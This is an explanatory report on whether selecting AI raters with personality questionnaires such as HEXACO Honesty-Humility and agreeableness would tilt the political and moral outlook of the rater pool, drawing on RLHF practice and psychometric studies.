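# Does screening AI raters for good character select one moral outlook?

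## Character screens for AI raters and how moral outlook is measured

Companies that build AI chatbots pay *raters* (also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) to compare and score the models' answers, then use those judgements to train the models. Since raters help decide how a model behaves, one proposal is to choose them for good character. Under such a rule, called a character screen, a developer would give applicants a questionnaire about their honesty, their kindness or the place of morality in their lives, and admit those who score well.

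Scores on such questionnaires may correlate with political orientation, religiosity and moral outlook, so a screen meant to find honest people may also favour people of one political or religious leaning. The skew is the difference in outlook between the screened pool and the reference population, which is the group the pool ought to resemble (all applicants, the model's users or the general public). Such a correlation can arise because people on one side really have more of the trait, because the wording of a question leads equally honest people to answer it differently, or because the scale defines virtue in a way that one side would dispute.

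### From ratings to model behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps. Raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model that can score any output, and uses the scores to adjust the language model.

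OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, shows the steps in detail. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the work, a team of about 40 contractors first wrote good answers by hand, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts and trained the reward model on the pairs, using this rule:

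probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and OpenAI trained the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

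That last stage can magnify the majority's lead when raters disagree. Suppose they split 60 to 40 over two answers to a moral question. A reward model that fits the split scores the majority's answer about 0.4 points higher, so the language model gets a higher reward every time it gives that answer. The drift penalty limits the effect, but the model may still end up far more one-sided than the raters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they depend just as much on the raters' choices.

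### How developers have chosen raters

OpenAI found its contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and used a screening test to look for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful text. Much of the test measured how well applicants' labels agreed with those of OpenAI's own researchers, and those who agreed best were chosen for the work, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). The survey also lists a good education and excellent English among the qualities developers have looked for.

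Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without giving them the test. These unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened raters did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, against 73%). This is weak evidence that the test had not selected an eccentric group. But the raters were comparing a much better model with a much worse one, mostly on everyday writing tasks, where people of any outlook would probably make the same choices.

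Anthropic took a looser approach the same year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited experienced US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The researchers guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. They did not filter workers by how often they agreed with the researchers, and a later check found that the two groups agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

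Neither of these rules is neutral about outlook. A test of agreement with researchers on sensitive text favours applicants who see such text as the researchers do, and a preference for sophisticated prose probably favours the well educated. The fair comparison for a character screen is therefore with rules like these rather than with an imaginary, unselected pool.

A character screen would also come before any rating begins, but OpenAI and Anthropic looked at samples of work, whereas a personality questionnaire collects people's descriptions of themselves. Whether it makes sense to select raters this way depends partly on their role. Coyne points out that raters may extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or exercise authority on the public's behalf.

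A search of research preprints found no developer or data company that uses a personality or integrity questionnaire to select raters. The search did not cover data companies' hiring pages, so some may do this without publishing it. Researchers have measured raters' characters for other reasons. *P1SCO* (2026), a study of how people label the social content of text, tested its annotators on the Big Five, the standard model of personality traits, and found only small correlations between the traits and the labels. For *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset on hate speech and morality, five graduate students completed a survey of psychological and social measures before they began annotating. The group leaned liberal and had higher household incomes and more schooling than average. The researchers published these results so that others could account for them, and did not use them to select annotators.

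### Three measures of good character

*Honesty-Humility* is the sixth factor that Ashton and Lee added to the Big Five when they proposed the HEXACO model of personality. *Big-Five, MPTI, Eysenck or HEXACO* (2021) lists its four facets, or narrower traits, as sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), drawing on the HEXACO inventory, describes people with very high scores as avoiding manipulation, feeling little temptation to break rules, and caring little for luxury or special status. Very low scorers flatter others to get what they want and will break rules for profit. The trait is appealing as a criterion for choosing raters because a rater whom nobody watches closely can earn more by clicking through tasks carelessly.

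*Agreeableness* is a broad trait of kindness and cooperation, but HEXACO and the Big Five define it differently. In HEXACO it consists of forgivingness, gentleness, flexibility and patience, which roughly means being slow to anger. HEXACO places empathy under a separate factor, Emotionality, while Big Five agreeableness includes compassion. Screens for agreeableness may therefore admit different people depending on which model they use.

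*Moral identity* is how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image (internalization) and to how they present themselves to others (symbolization). It concerns how much morality matters to someone, not what they think morality requires. In *How are moral foundations associated with empathic traits and moral identity?*, Dawson, Han and Choi (2021) measured both in an online survey to see how they relate.

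### What a correlation of −.20 looks like

Researchers report the link between a trait and an outlook as a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. For political orientation, a positive sign here means more right-wing, so a trait with *r* = −.20 is somewhat more common on the left.

Picture 200 applicants, and divide them into the 100 who score higher on the trait and the 100 who score lower. If the trait had nothing to do with politics, each hundred would hold about 50 people to the left of the whole group's political midpoint and 50 to the right of it. With *r* = −.20, the higher scorers come out at about 56 left and 44 right, and the lower scorers the other way round. (The numbers assume that both measures follow a bell curve.)

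The standard deviation is the usual measure of how far people spread around their average. With *r* = −.20, people who score one standard deviation above average on the trait are, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation to the left of the average politically. In a survey of about 700 people in *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, answers on political orientation had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a fifth of a standard deviation is 0.28 of a point.

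Squaring *r* gives .04, so the trait accounts for only 4% of the variance in political orientation. Guessing one applicant's politics from the trait score would be barely more accurate than chance. But a screen acts on whole pools of applicants, where a tilt of six people in every hundred is quite visible.

### Measures of political and moral outlook

The simplest way to measure people's politics is to ask them a single question. In *The Moral Foundations of Desired Cultural Tightness*, Italian students placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left-wing) to 7 (right-wing). American researchers more often label the ends "liberal" and "conservative".

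Two longer questionnaires measure attitudes often associated with the political right. *Social dominance orientation*, or SDO, is acceptance of hierarchy and inequality between groups. *Right-wing authoritarianism*, or RWA, is support for tradition, obedience to authority and punishment of people who break norms. In the *Moral trade‐offs* survey, political self-placement correlated .52 with SDO and .50 with RWA, and the two correlated .45 with each other. These correlations are strong by the standards of the field, but many conservatives could still score low on both.

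A trait used to screen raters may look nearly neutral on one of these measures of outlook and far from neutral on another. In the same survey, concern about harm to others correlated −.24 with political self-placement, −.42 with SDO and only −.11 with RWA. Checking a screen against left-right placement alone could therefore miss a stronger association with SDO.

*Religiosity* is how religious a person is in belief, practice or self-description. It needs to be measured separately from politics because political views do not fully predict it.

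The last and broadest measure is based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five types. Care and fairness are the *individualizing* foundations, because they concern how individuals treat one another. Loyalty, authority and purity are the *binding* foundations, because they concern the life of a group. *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* reports correlations between .30 and .57 for these three with religiosity. The standard instrument, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has six items for each foundation. In the first half, people rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One authority item is "Whether or not someone showed a lack of respect for authority", and one care item is about whether someone suffered emotionally. In the second half, people agree or disagree with moral statements.

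*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses data from 1,282 Norwegians as a human benchmark. Scores on each foundation range from 6 to 36. The averages were about 27 for care and for fairness, and between 20 and 22 for the three binding foundations. Care and fairness correlated .61 with each other, and the binding foundations correlated .64 to .67 among themselves, while correlations across the two groups ran from .08 to .37. This gives some support for dividing the foundations into two groups, but the groups are not opposites, since people who care more about loyalty do not care less about harm. The items within each foundation are only moderately consistent with each other (reliabilities of .62 to .72, where 1 is perfect). Noise of that size usually makes correlations with other measures look weaker than they are.

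Fairness is the least settled of the five foundations. A revised questionnaire splits it into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* groups equality with care and proportionality with the binding foundations, following the pattern researchers found when they developed the new version. Its working hypothesis is that conservatives endorse proportionality more. The claim that the left "cares more about fairness" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind of fairness the questionnaire items described.

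### How moral foundations relate to politics

The idea that left and right rely on different moral foundations goes back to *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009). Its four studies used, in turn, ratings of what is morally relevant, judgements of statements and scenarios, reactions to taboo trade-offs, and counts of moral words in sermons. In all four, liberals endorsed or used care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives drew on all five more equally.

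Much of the later evidence came from YourMorals.org, a website where anyone can fill in the questionnaires, so its users are a poor sample of the population. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) therefore pooled 605 results from 89 samples, keeping 33,804 independently recruited people apart from 192,870 users of the website. The basic pattern held up, but the links between moral foundations and political orientation were about twice as strong among the website's users as among everyone else, according to Young's (2021) summary for the British Psychological Society, *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* This is probably because people who seek out a morality questionnaire are unusually interested in politics.

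A newer meta-analysis, *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026), pooled 175 samples with 96,851 people from 89 countries plus Hong Kong and Taiwan. It describes its results as quite similar in size to those of Kivikangas and colleagues. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a count out of the 100 higher scorers; a foundation with no link to politics would show 50.

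| Foundation | Pooled *r* with right-wing or conservative identity | Of 100 higher scorers, number right of the political midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −.15 | 45 |
| Fairness | −.24 | 42 |
| Loyalty | .28 | 59 |
| Authority | .39 | 63 |
| Purity | .36 | 62 |

Binding moral foundations, such as authority, separate left from right more sharply than individualizing ones, such as care. A screen that happened to reward respect for authority would therefore shift a pool of raters to the right more than a screen that rewarded care would shift it to the left.

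The results behind these averages vary widely, and more than nine-tenths of the variation among Castilla-Estévez's samples reflects real differences between them rather than sampling error. Even outside the USA, samples from YourMorals.org, where all users had to answer in English, showed links with the binding foundations that were stronger by roughly .12 to .17. Samples that took the standard 30-item questionnaire showed links that were stronger by .12 to .20 than samples that took other scales built on the same theory. These differences are large relative to a pooled value of .28 or .39, so a good part of the gap between left and right depends on who answered and which questionnaire they took.

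The link between politics and moral foundations also varies by country, race and sex. Castilla-Estévez found it stronger in individualistic countries, and weaker in traditional ones and in samples that lean right. Among Black Americans it is weak or absent. Young describes only a very weak association of conservatism with authority and purity, and *Remapping the foundations of morality* reports that the same meta-analysis found correlations close to zero in Black samples for all five foundations. Kivikangas himself, in a plain-language account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, adds that among Black and Hispanic people with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ at all. Conservative women cared about harm roughly as much as liberal women, so conservative men accounted for the whole gap in care.

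A correlation measured among English-speaking website users with a keen interest in politics is the wrong one to use for raters in Nairobi or Manila, and it may be wrong for many raters in the United States. It is safest for the developer to measure the correlation among its own applicants.

Political labels mean different things in different countries. In Latvia and other formerly communist states, for example, people often associate conservatism with the left. Kivikangas reports that, outside the United States, the liberal-conservative scale relates mainly to social issues and reflects differences over loyalty, authority and purity, whereas the left-right scale relates to economic issues and reflects differences over harm and cheating. Castilla-Estévez tested for this and found no significant effect of the labels, so it is unsettled whether the two scales differ in this way. A developer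 that recruits raters in several countries would do better to ask about economic and social views separately, because the same score of 6 out of 7 may describe quite different people in Riga and Ohio.

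## Check Honesty-Humility for political skew

On average, people on the left score somewhat higher on Honesty-Humility than people on the right, even though none of its questions mentions a party, a policy or a religion. The absence of such questions makes it look like the safest of the three measures for a character screen. The size of the left-right gap depends on the country, on which facets the developer uses, and on whether "right-wing" means accepting inequality or respecting authority.

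### What the scale asks

The full HEXACO inventory has 200 statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Few applicants for a rating job would sit through all of them. Ashton and Lee (2009), in *The HEXACO–60*, cut the list to 60, which most students can finish in under ten minutes. Ten of the 60 measure Honesty-Humility, and they cover the four facets that Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, describe:

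- *Sincerity* means being genuine with people instead of working on them for favours. In one item, people say whether they would flatter their way to a pay rise if they expected it to work.
- *Fairness* means avoiding fraud and corruption. People say whether they would turn down any bribe, whatever its size.
- *Greed avoidance* means having little interest in wealth, luxury and status. People say how much they would enjoy having costly possessions.
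- *Modesty* means seeing oneself as an ordinary person. People say whether they deserve more respect than others do.

Sincerity and fairness make up the honesty half of the scale, and greed avoidance and modesty make up the humility half. The fairness facet is about not cheating, whereas the fairness foundation in moral foundations theory also covers equality. Greed avoidance differs from the other facets because people can score low on it without deceiving or looking down on anyone. Someone who earns money honestly and enjoys spending it loses points, though people may disagree about whether that is a failing.

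The scale measures something besides politics. Ashton and Lee compared 462 students' scores with ratings from close acquaintances and found a correlation of .54. *The Nomological Net of the HEXACO Model of Personality*, a meta-analysis of 436 samples, found that the trait relates chiefly to exploitation, or how readily people take advantage of others. Developers want to know something close to this about raters who work unsupervised.

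*Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* found that people high in Honesty-Humility gave away more than low scorers in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. In a "generosity game", where players could raise their partner's payoff at no cost to themselves, high and low scorers behaved alike. The researchers inferred that the trait is closer to egalitarianism and fairness than to benevolence, although low scorers accounted for more of the contrast between the games than high scorers did. If high scorers dislike taking more than their share, a link with political views about equality is not surprising.

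### The link with left and right in 33 countries

The largest test of the political link, published in 2018, used data from the website where anyone can take the HEXACO test. Between October 2014 and October 2016, 141,492 people in 33 countries completed a 100-item version in English and passed checks on the quality of their answers. They could also place themselves on a seven-point scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. Since 68% of them came from the United States or the United Kingdom, the researchers calculated the correlation within each country and took an unweighted average, so a country with a few hundred respondents counted as much as one with tens of thousands.

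The average correlation between Honesty-Humility and right-wing orientation was −.21, the strongest for any of the six HEXACO factors. Openness to Experience came next, at −.17. If 200 applicants took the test in a country with this average correlation, about 57 of the 100 higher scorers would be to the left of the group's political midpoint and 43 to the right.

Little of this gap seems to come from sex. Women scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on Honesty-Humility in Ashton and Lee's two samples, and they leaned slightly to the left in the 33-country data, but the political correlations hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for sex and age. A screen on this scale would probably raise the share of women in the pool as well as shift its politics.

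The link between Honesty-Humility and political orientation comes mostly from the humility half. Greed avoidance correlated −.25 with right-wing orientation, and modesty −.19. The researchers suggested that people who do not pursue wealth and status may be more willing to oppose systems that produce inequality, and that people with a strong sense of entitlement may be comfortable in a hierarchy. The correlations were weaker for sincerity (−.11) and fairness (−.07), and on this evidence people on the right refuse bribes nearly as often as people on the left.

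A smaller study gives a different ranking of the facets. Kajonius and Dåderman (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Honesty-Humility, the Big Five, and Liberal Values*, gave 202 Swedish psychology students a 40-item Honesty-Humility scale and three statements about politics, which covered support for feminism, the importance of equality as a political issue and the importance of distributing resources. Overall Honesty-Humility correlated .36 with this measure of liberal values. The signs in the table differ because higher scores are more left-wing on the Swedish measure and more right-wing on the 33-country measure.

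| Part of the scale | *r* with right-wing orientation, 33 countries | *r* with liberal values, Swedish students |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | −.11 | .19 |
| Fairness | −.07 | .34 |
| Greed avoidance | −.25 | .21 |
| Modesty | −.19 | .30 |
| Whole scale | −.21 | .36 |

Fairness had the weakest link in the 33 countries and the strongest in Sweden. With about 200 students, a difference of .13 between two facets could easily be chance, so the Swedish ranking is weak evidence by itself. The two studies also measured different things. Kajonius and Dåderman asked students about equality and never asked them to place themselves on the left or right. In their measure, the statement about resources had by far the strongest correlation with Honesty-Humility (.46), while feminism had almost none (.12). A student can evidently score high on the trait and favour redistribution without favouring every cause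 of the left.

The facet figures affect which version of the test a developer should choose. In the Swedish data, the two facets within each half of the scale correlate at .46. If that holds elsewhere, a score from the honesty items alone would correlate about −.11 with right-wing orientation in an average country, and one from the humility items alone about −.26. Honesty accounts for six of the ten items in the 60-item version but only half of those in the 100-item version, which has four items per facet, so the shorter test probably skews a pool slightly less. However, the shorter test is poorly suited to finding out which facet is responsible, because Ashton and Lee warn that its facet scores, each based on only two or three items, are rather unreliable.

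### Why a Danish pool may shift and an American one may not

The correlation averaged −.21 but varied widely between countries. It was in the −.30s in Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Belgium, Austria, Croatia and Mexico, and close to zero in the United States, the Philippines, Indonesia, Pakistan and Slovakia. The same screen could therefore select quite different pools in Denmark and the United States. The higher-scoring hundred would contain about 61 people left of the midpoint if the correlation were −.35, but about 52 if it were −.05, a skew too small to notice.

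The researchers' explanation is that personality can influence politics more in developed countries, where people tend to be better educated and discuss public issues more openly, so they can find the political position that suits their character. In line with this, the link between Honesty-Humility and the left was stronger in countries with a higher Human Development Index, a United Nations score that combines life expectancy, education and income. Across the 33 countries, the index correlated −.52 with the size of the link (negative because the link itself is negative).

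This account doesn't fit the United States, the country that matters most to many AI developers, which is highly developed but shows almost no link. It also doesn't fit Mexico, which is less developed but shows one of the strongest links. Thirty-three countries is a small sample for this purpose, and neighbours such as Denmark and Norway are hardly independent cases. The more developed countries were also much less religious (the two measures correlated −.77), so religion could explain the pattern equally well.

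Another possible explanation is cultural "tightness", or how strictly a society enforces its norms. In the 21 countries with tightness data, the link between Honesty-Humility and politics was weaker in tighter cultures. Strict norms may leave people less free to hold the politics that suit them. But tightness explains the American result no better than development does, unless the United States counts as a tight culture.

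In the United States, where religious people lean right, religiosity may hide part of the link between Honesty-Humility and political views. The same study found that religiosity masked part of a link between altruism and leaning left there, but the researchers did not report the same test for Honesty-Humility. For now, nobody can predict the correlation for a new country from its level of development.

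Recruiting in several countries makes it harder to set a fair cut-off. The researchers found that the facets grouped into the same six factors everywhere, so it is reasonable to compare correlations between countries, but the data did not support comparing average scores. If a developer applies one cut-off to applicants in Oslo and Manila, it may be stricter in one city for reasons unrelated to honesty.

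The people in the study were also unusual in that they had sought out a personality test, could take it in English, and were better educated than their compatriots. Half of the Pakistani respondents had a professional or graduate degree. The researchers expect that sampling such people made the countries look more alike than they are, because educated English speakers in Karachi and London probably resemble each other more than the two general populations do.

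This weakness matters less for judging raters than for judging whole countries. Many raters also work online in English, so the website's visitors may resemble an actual applicant pool more than a random sample of Pakistanis would. There is also less reason to expect the inflated political links found among users of YourMorals.org, because visitors came to the HEXACO site to learn about their personalities and the question on politics was optional. Still, both groups chose to take part, and no one has shown that either resembles people who apply for rating work.

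### Equality and authority

A single left-right scale combines two attitudes that Honesty-Humility may affect differently. In 2010, Lee, Ashton and three colleagues studied American adults along with Canadian and South Korean students. They measured social dominance orientation (SDO), which is acceptance of inequality between groups, and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), which is support for tradition and authority. People low in Honesty-Humility scored higher on SDO, while higher RWA was associated instead with low Openness to Experience.

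Leone, Chirumbolo and Desimoni (2012), in *The impact of the HEXACO personality model in predicting socio-political attitudes*, found the same division among 344 people, and a stronger link between Honesty-Humility and SDO among those interested in politics. Screening a pool of raters who seldom follow politics may therefore shift its views on equality less than the published correlations suggest.

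In a nationally representative random sample of 5,741 people in New Zealand, Honesty-Humility was again among the main correlates of one component of SDO, the wish for some groups to dominate others. This is useful support because it doesn't rely on students or website visitors.

The evidence on RWA is less consistent. A 2010 study of 454 undergraduates by Sibley, Harding and colleagues found that people high in Honesty-Humility scored lower on SDO but higher on RWA after controlling for the other HEXACO traits. Their explanation, as Kajonius and Dåderman report it, is that honest and humble people want to protect social cohesion and collective security. An Italian study by Chirumbolo and Leone, also from 2010, found that people high in Honesty-Humility scored lower on RWA.

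The sign matters because opposite shifts can cancel out on a left-right scale. Suppose Honesty-Humility correlates −.30 with SDO and +.10 with RWA. If the two attitudes relate to each other and to political self-placement as they did in the *Moral trade‐offs* survey, and the trait affects self-placement only through them, Honesty-Humility would correlate only −.08 with right-wing orientation. Applicants who scored one standard deviation above average on the trait would then average 0.30 standard deviations lower on SDO but only 0.08 standard deviations further left.

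If the correlation with RWA is instead −.20, the left-right correlation strengthens to −.18, close to the 33-country average. Countries may differ because Honesty-Humility relates to RWA differently in each, but the 33-country study had only the single political question and could not test this.

A large twin study supports the view that high scorers are lower on both attitudes. De Vries, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2021), in *Relations between HEXACO personality and ideology variables are mostly genetic in nature*, studied 7,067 twins and siblings of twins, including 1,376 complete pairs. Comparing twins lets researchers estimate a genetic correlation, which measures how far the same genes influence two traits. The genetic correlations between Honesty-Humility and the study's ideology scales, which covered both RWA and SDO, ranged from −.31 to −.43.

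Genetic correlations are usually larger than the correlations a developer would see in test scores, because genes account for only part of the differences between people. In this study, they accounted for between 34% and 58% of the differences in each trait. At those levels, the genetic correlations would by themselves produce ordinary correlations of between −.11 and −.25. These correlations are modest, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that Honesty-Humility is unrelated to authoritarianism, and even harder to reconcile with a positive link.

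Some of the disagreement probably comes from method. Sibley and colleagues modelled the six traits together, so their positive result describes Honesty-Humility after controlling for Openness and the other traits. A screen uses applicants' raw scores, so the plain correlation is the relevant one. On balance, it is safest to expect high scorers to be clearly lower on SDO and perhaps somewhat lower on RWA, and to check the RWA result in each pool.

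The twin study also found that growing up in the same home had a negligible effect on personality or ideology, so the link with Honesty-Humility is unlikely to come mainly from parents who teach their children both modesty and left-wing politics. This does not show that honesty leads people to the left. The genetic results also do not rule out bias in the questions, because an item that partly measured a political attitude would also pick up the inherited part of that attitude.

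It is unclear whether the humility half also accounts for the link with support for equality. Leone and colleagues found in their sample of 344 that the humility facets were the ones uniquely connected to ideology. But another Italian study by the same three researchers found that the honesty and humility facets had about equally strong links with low SDO. The Swedish students' results also link fairness to support for equality. Dropping the questions about money and status would probably reduce the left-right skew, but might leave much of the skew on equality.

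### Moral foundations

A search found no figures for the correlations between Honesty-Humility and the five moral foundations, though researchers have collected the data needed to calculate them. *An empirical study on attitudes toward gambling when sportswashing is involved*, for example, gave the same people the HEXACO-60 and a 20-item moral foundations questionnaire.

Honesty-Humility goes with low SDO, and so does concern about harm to others. A screen on Honesty-Humility would therefore probably admit people who put somewhat more weight on care, and perhaps on fairness where the questions are about equality. This is a guess and doesn't replace a direct measurement, because two traits can both go with low SDO and still be unrelated to each other. For the binding foundations, even the direction is uncertain, because authority overlaps with RWA, on which the studies disagree, and purity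 is tied to religiosity, which has its own relation to honesty.

Short questionnaires will make any such link look weaker than it is. In the gambling study, reliability was .70 for Honesty-Humility and ranged from .59 to .74 for the foundations. At those reliabilities, a true correlation of −.30 would appear as roughly −.19 to −.22, so a small correlation from a short test is weak evidence that a screen is neutral.

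### Measuring the skew among applicants

A developer can settle most of these uncertainties for its own pool by giving applicants the personality test along with separate questions on left-right placement, SDO and RWA. If raters will judge answers on a contested subject, questions on that subject are worth adding, because a pool that looks balanced on the left-right scale could still lean heavily to one side on climate policy, for example. *HEXACO personality dimensions as predictors of environmental attitudes, socio-moral orientations* paired the HEXACO-60 with measures of environmental concern and views on climate change.

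The sample has to be fairly large. The 33-country study left out any country with fewer than 250 respondents, because correlations in small samples are unstable. Even with 250 applicants, a correlation of −.21 has a margin of error of about ±.12, which is small enough to distinguish a Danish pattern from an American one, but not −.21 from −.11. With 1,000 applicants, the margin falls to about ±.06. The developer should calculate the correlation separately for each country, since a pool half from Denmark and half from the United States would give an average that fits neither.

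The timing of the questions also matters. Almost all the evidence above comes from people who had nothing to gain from looking honest, and the students in Sweden answered anonymously. Applicants for paid work have a reason to say they would refuse a bribe, and those who would take one have the fewest qualms about lying about it. If people on the left and right exaggerate equally, faking mostly adds noise, which weakens both the political skew and the selection for honesty. If one side exaggerates more, the skew could grow, shrink or reverse, and results from volunteers cannot show which. The developer therefore needs personality scores from applicants who took the test while competing for the work. The developer should ask the political questions afterwards and promise that the answers will not affect who gets hired. Otherwise, many applicants will state the political views they think the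 company wants.

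## Check agreeableness, and its compassion and politeness parts separately

Agreeableness has two parts, compassion and politeness, which are linked to politics in opposite directions. A screen based on the trait could therefore be skewed if it favors one part. This is easy to miss because people on the left and right get almost the same average scores for agreeableness overall, which makes it look like a safer basis for a character screen than Honesty-Humility. The Big Five and HEXACO models also use the name "agreeableness" for different traits. Before judging the skew, a developer needs to know which test it is using and how many of the questions measure compassion and how many measure politeness.

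### Two traits with one name

Both models include gentleness in agreeableness, but they divide the rest of good nature differently. The table summarizes the main differences set out in the 33-country study.

| Characteristic | Where the Big Five puts it | Where HEXACO puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Gentleness | Agreeableness | Agreeableness |
| Quick temper | Mainly neuroticism | Low agreeableness |
| Sentimentality | Mainly agreeableness | Emotionality |
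| Honesty and humility | Partly agreeableness, in some tests | Honesty-Humility |

A warm-hearted applicant with a short temper may score high on agreeableness in a Big Five test and low in a HEXACO one. Someone patient and forgiving who is seldom moved by other people's troubles may get the opposite results.

Political findings from one model don't carry over to the other either. In the 33-country data, Openness had the second-strongest link with right-wing orientation of the six HEXACO factors (−.17), so HEXACO agreeableness must have had a weaker average link. HEXACO tests also have a separate altruism scale, which draws on Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Emotionality, and people who scored high on it leaned left. Zettler and Hilbig tested it in Germany in 2010 and found that altruism had a stronger link with political orientation than any of the six main factors. A developer that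 adds the altruism scale to select kind raters may therefore introduce more political skew than it would by selecting for HEXACO agreeableness.

### Why the total comes out near zero

Most research on politics and agreeableness uses the Big Five. Sibley, Osborne and Duckitt pooled such studies in 2012 and found that right-wing orientation correlated −.18 with openness but had essentially no correlation with agreeableness. In a later meta-analysis of 232 samples and 575,691 people, conservatism again correlated most strongly with openness (−.145), followed by conscientiousness (.076), so its correlation with agreeableness must lie between −.076 and .076. At either limit, 52 of every 100 people who score higher on agreeableness would be on one side of the political midpoint and 48 on the other.

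Some researchers think the link is more than negligible. *Tell Me Who You Vote for*, a review of personality and political orientation, calls the negative association between agreeableness and conservatism well established, though generally moderate. It adds that agreeableness, if it predicts anything, predicts support for social justice and redistribution, and that it relates more to social dominance orientation than to right-wing authoritarianism. German researchers who compared people's positions on current issues with those of the parties also found that agreeable people agreed less with right-of-centre parties.

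These results are compatible if agreeableness is related to views on equality but only weakly to left-right placement overall. In one study, most agreeableness facets of the NEO, a widely used Big Five test, correlated about −.28 with SDO. The exception, tender-mindedness, correlated much more strongly, but some of its items state political attitudes. A link of that size should pull agreeable people to the left. If their average position is still close to the centre, something else about them is probably pulling them to the right.

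### Compassion and politeness

That something may be politeness. Personality researchers have divided each Big Five trait into two "aspects" and built a 100-item questionnaire, the Big Five Aspect Scales, to measure all ten. The aspects of agreeableness are *compassion*, or emotional concern about others, and *politeness*, or respect for other people's needs and wishes, which has a lot to do with following social norms. The two usually go together, but a nurse may be tender with patients and rude to managers, and a courteous neighbour may feel little when others suffer.

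Hirsh, DeYoung and colleagues (2010), in *Compassionate liberals and polite conservatives*, measured compassion and politeness separately in two studies of political ideology and moral values. Compassion was associated with liberalism, egalitarianism, and the moral foundations of care and fairness. Politeness was associated with conservatism, moral traditionalism, and the authority foundation. Orderliness, one of the two aspects of conscientiousness, was also associated with conservatism. This suggests that politeness is linked to conservatism through respect for rules and roles rather than through kindness.

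Osborne, Wootton and Sibley also found in 2013 that compassion and politeness correlated with political views in opposite directions. The largest test came in 2021, when researchers gave Americans the Big Five Aspect Scales and a second questionnaire that also measures narrower traits. Their four samples ranged from 1,123 to 116,406 people. Liberals were again higher in compassion and lower in politeness.

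The pattern holds less well for votes than for ideology. *Aspect-Level Personality Characteristics of U.S. Presidential Candidate Supporters* covered 1,257 people in two studies of the 2016 and 2020 elections. The traits that predicted support for a candidate differed from those that predicted liberalism or conservatism in general. People who preferred Hillary Clinton were lower in politeness, as the earlier work would suggest, but compassion did not predict support for her. Neither trait predicted support for Bernie Sanders, who stood well to her left. A developer that only asked its raters how they voted could therefore miss an ideological skew, or mistake one politician's appeal for an ideological skew.

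### How two screens would move the pool

The opposite links of compassion and politeness to politics appear most clearly in a regression, which estimates the link for one trait among people who are equal on the other. Polite people also tend to be compassionate, so a simple correlation between politeness and politics partly reflects compassion.

Suppose that compassion correlates −.12 with right-wing orientation, politeness correlates .06, and the two correlate .50 with each other. (These figures are invented for the example.) The regression coefficient for politeness is then:

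(.06 − (−.12 × .50)) / (1 − .50²) = .12 / .75 = .16

The same calculation for compassion gives −.20. Among equally compassionate people, those who are one standard deviation more polite are on average 0.16 standard deviations further right. That is well over twice the difference expected from the correlation of .06, because more polite people are usually also more compassionate, and this comparison removes that difference.

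A screen doesn't hold compassion constant, so the plain correlation is again the figure that predicts how the pool changes. The table applies the invented figures to screens with different weightings of compassion and politeness.

| Screen | *r* with right-wing orientation | Of 100 higher scorers, left and right of the political midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion only | −.12 | 54 left, 46 right |
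| 80% compassion, 20% politeness | −.09 | 53 left, 47 right |
| Equal weights | −.03 | 51 left, 49 right |
| 20% compassion, 80% politeness | .03 | 49 left, 51 right |
| Politeness only | .06 | 48 left, 52 right |

The compassion-heavy screen moves the pool to the left, and the politeness-heavy one moves it slightly to the right. Equal weights almost remove the left-right skew, so a total agreeableness score can look neutral. With these figures, even a pure politeness screen has only a small effect, so a developer who reads the phrase "polite conservatives" may expect too large a shift.

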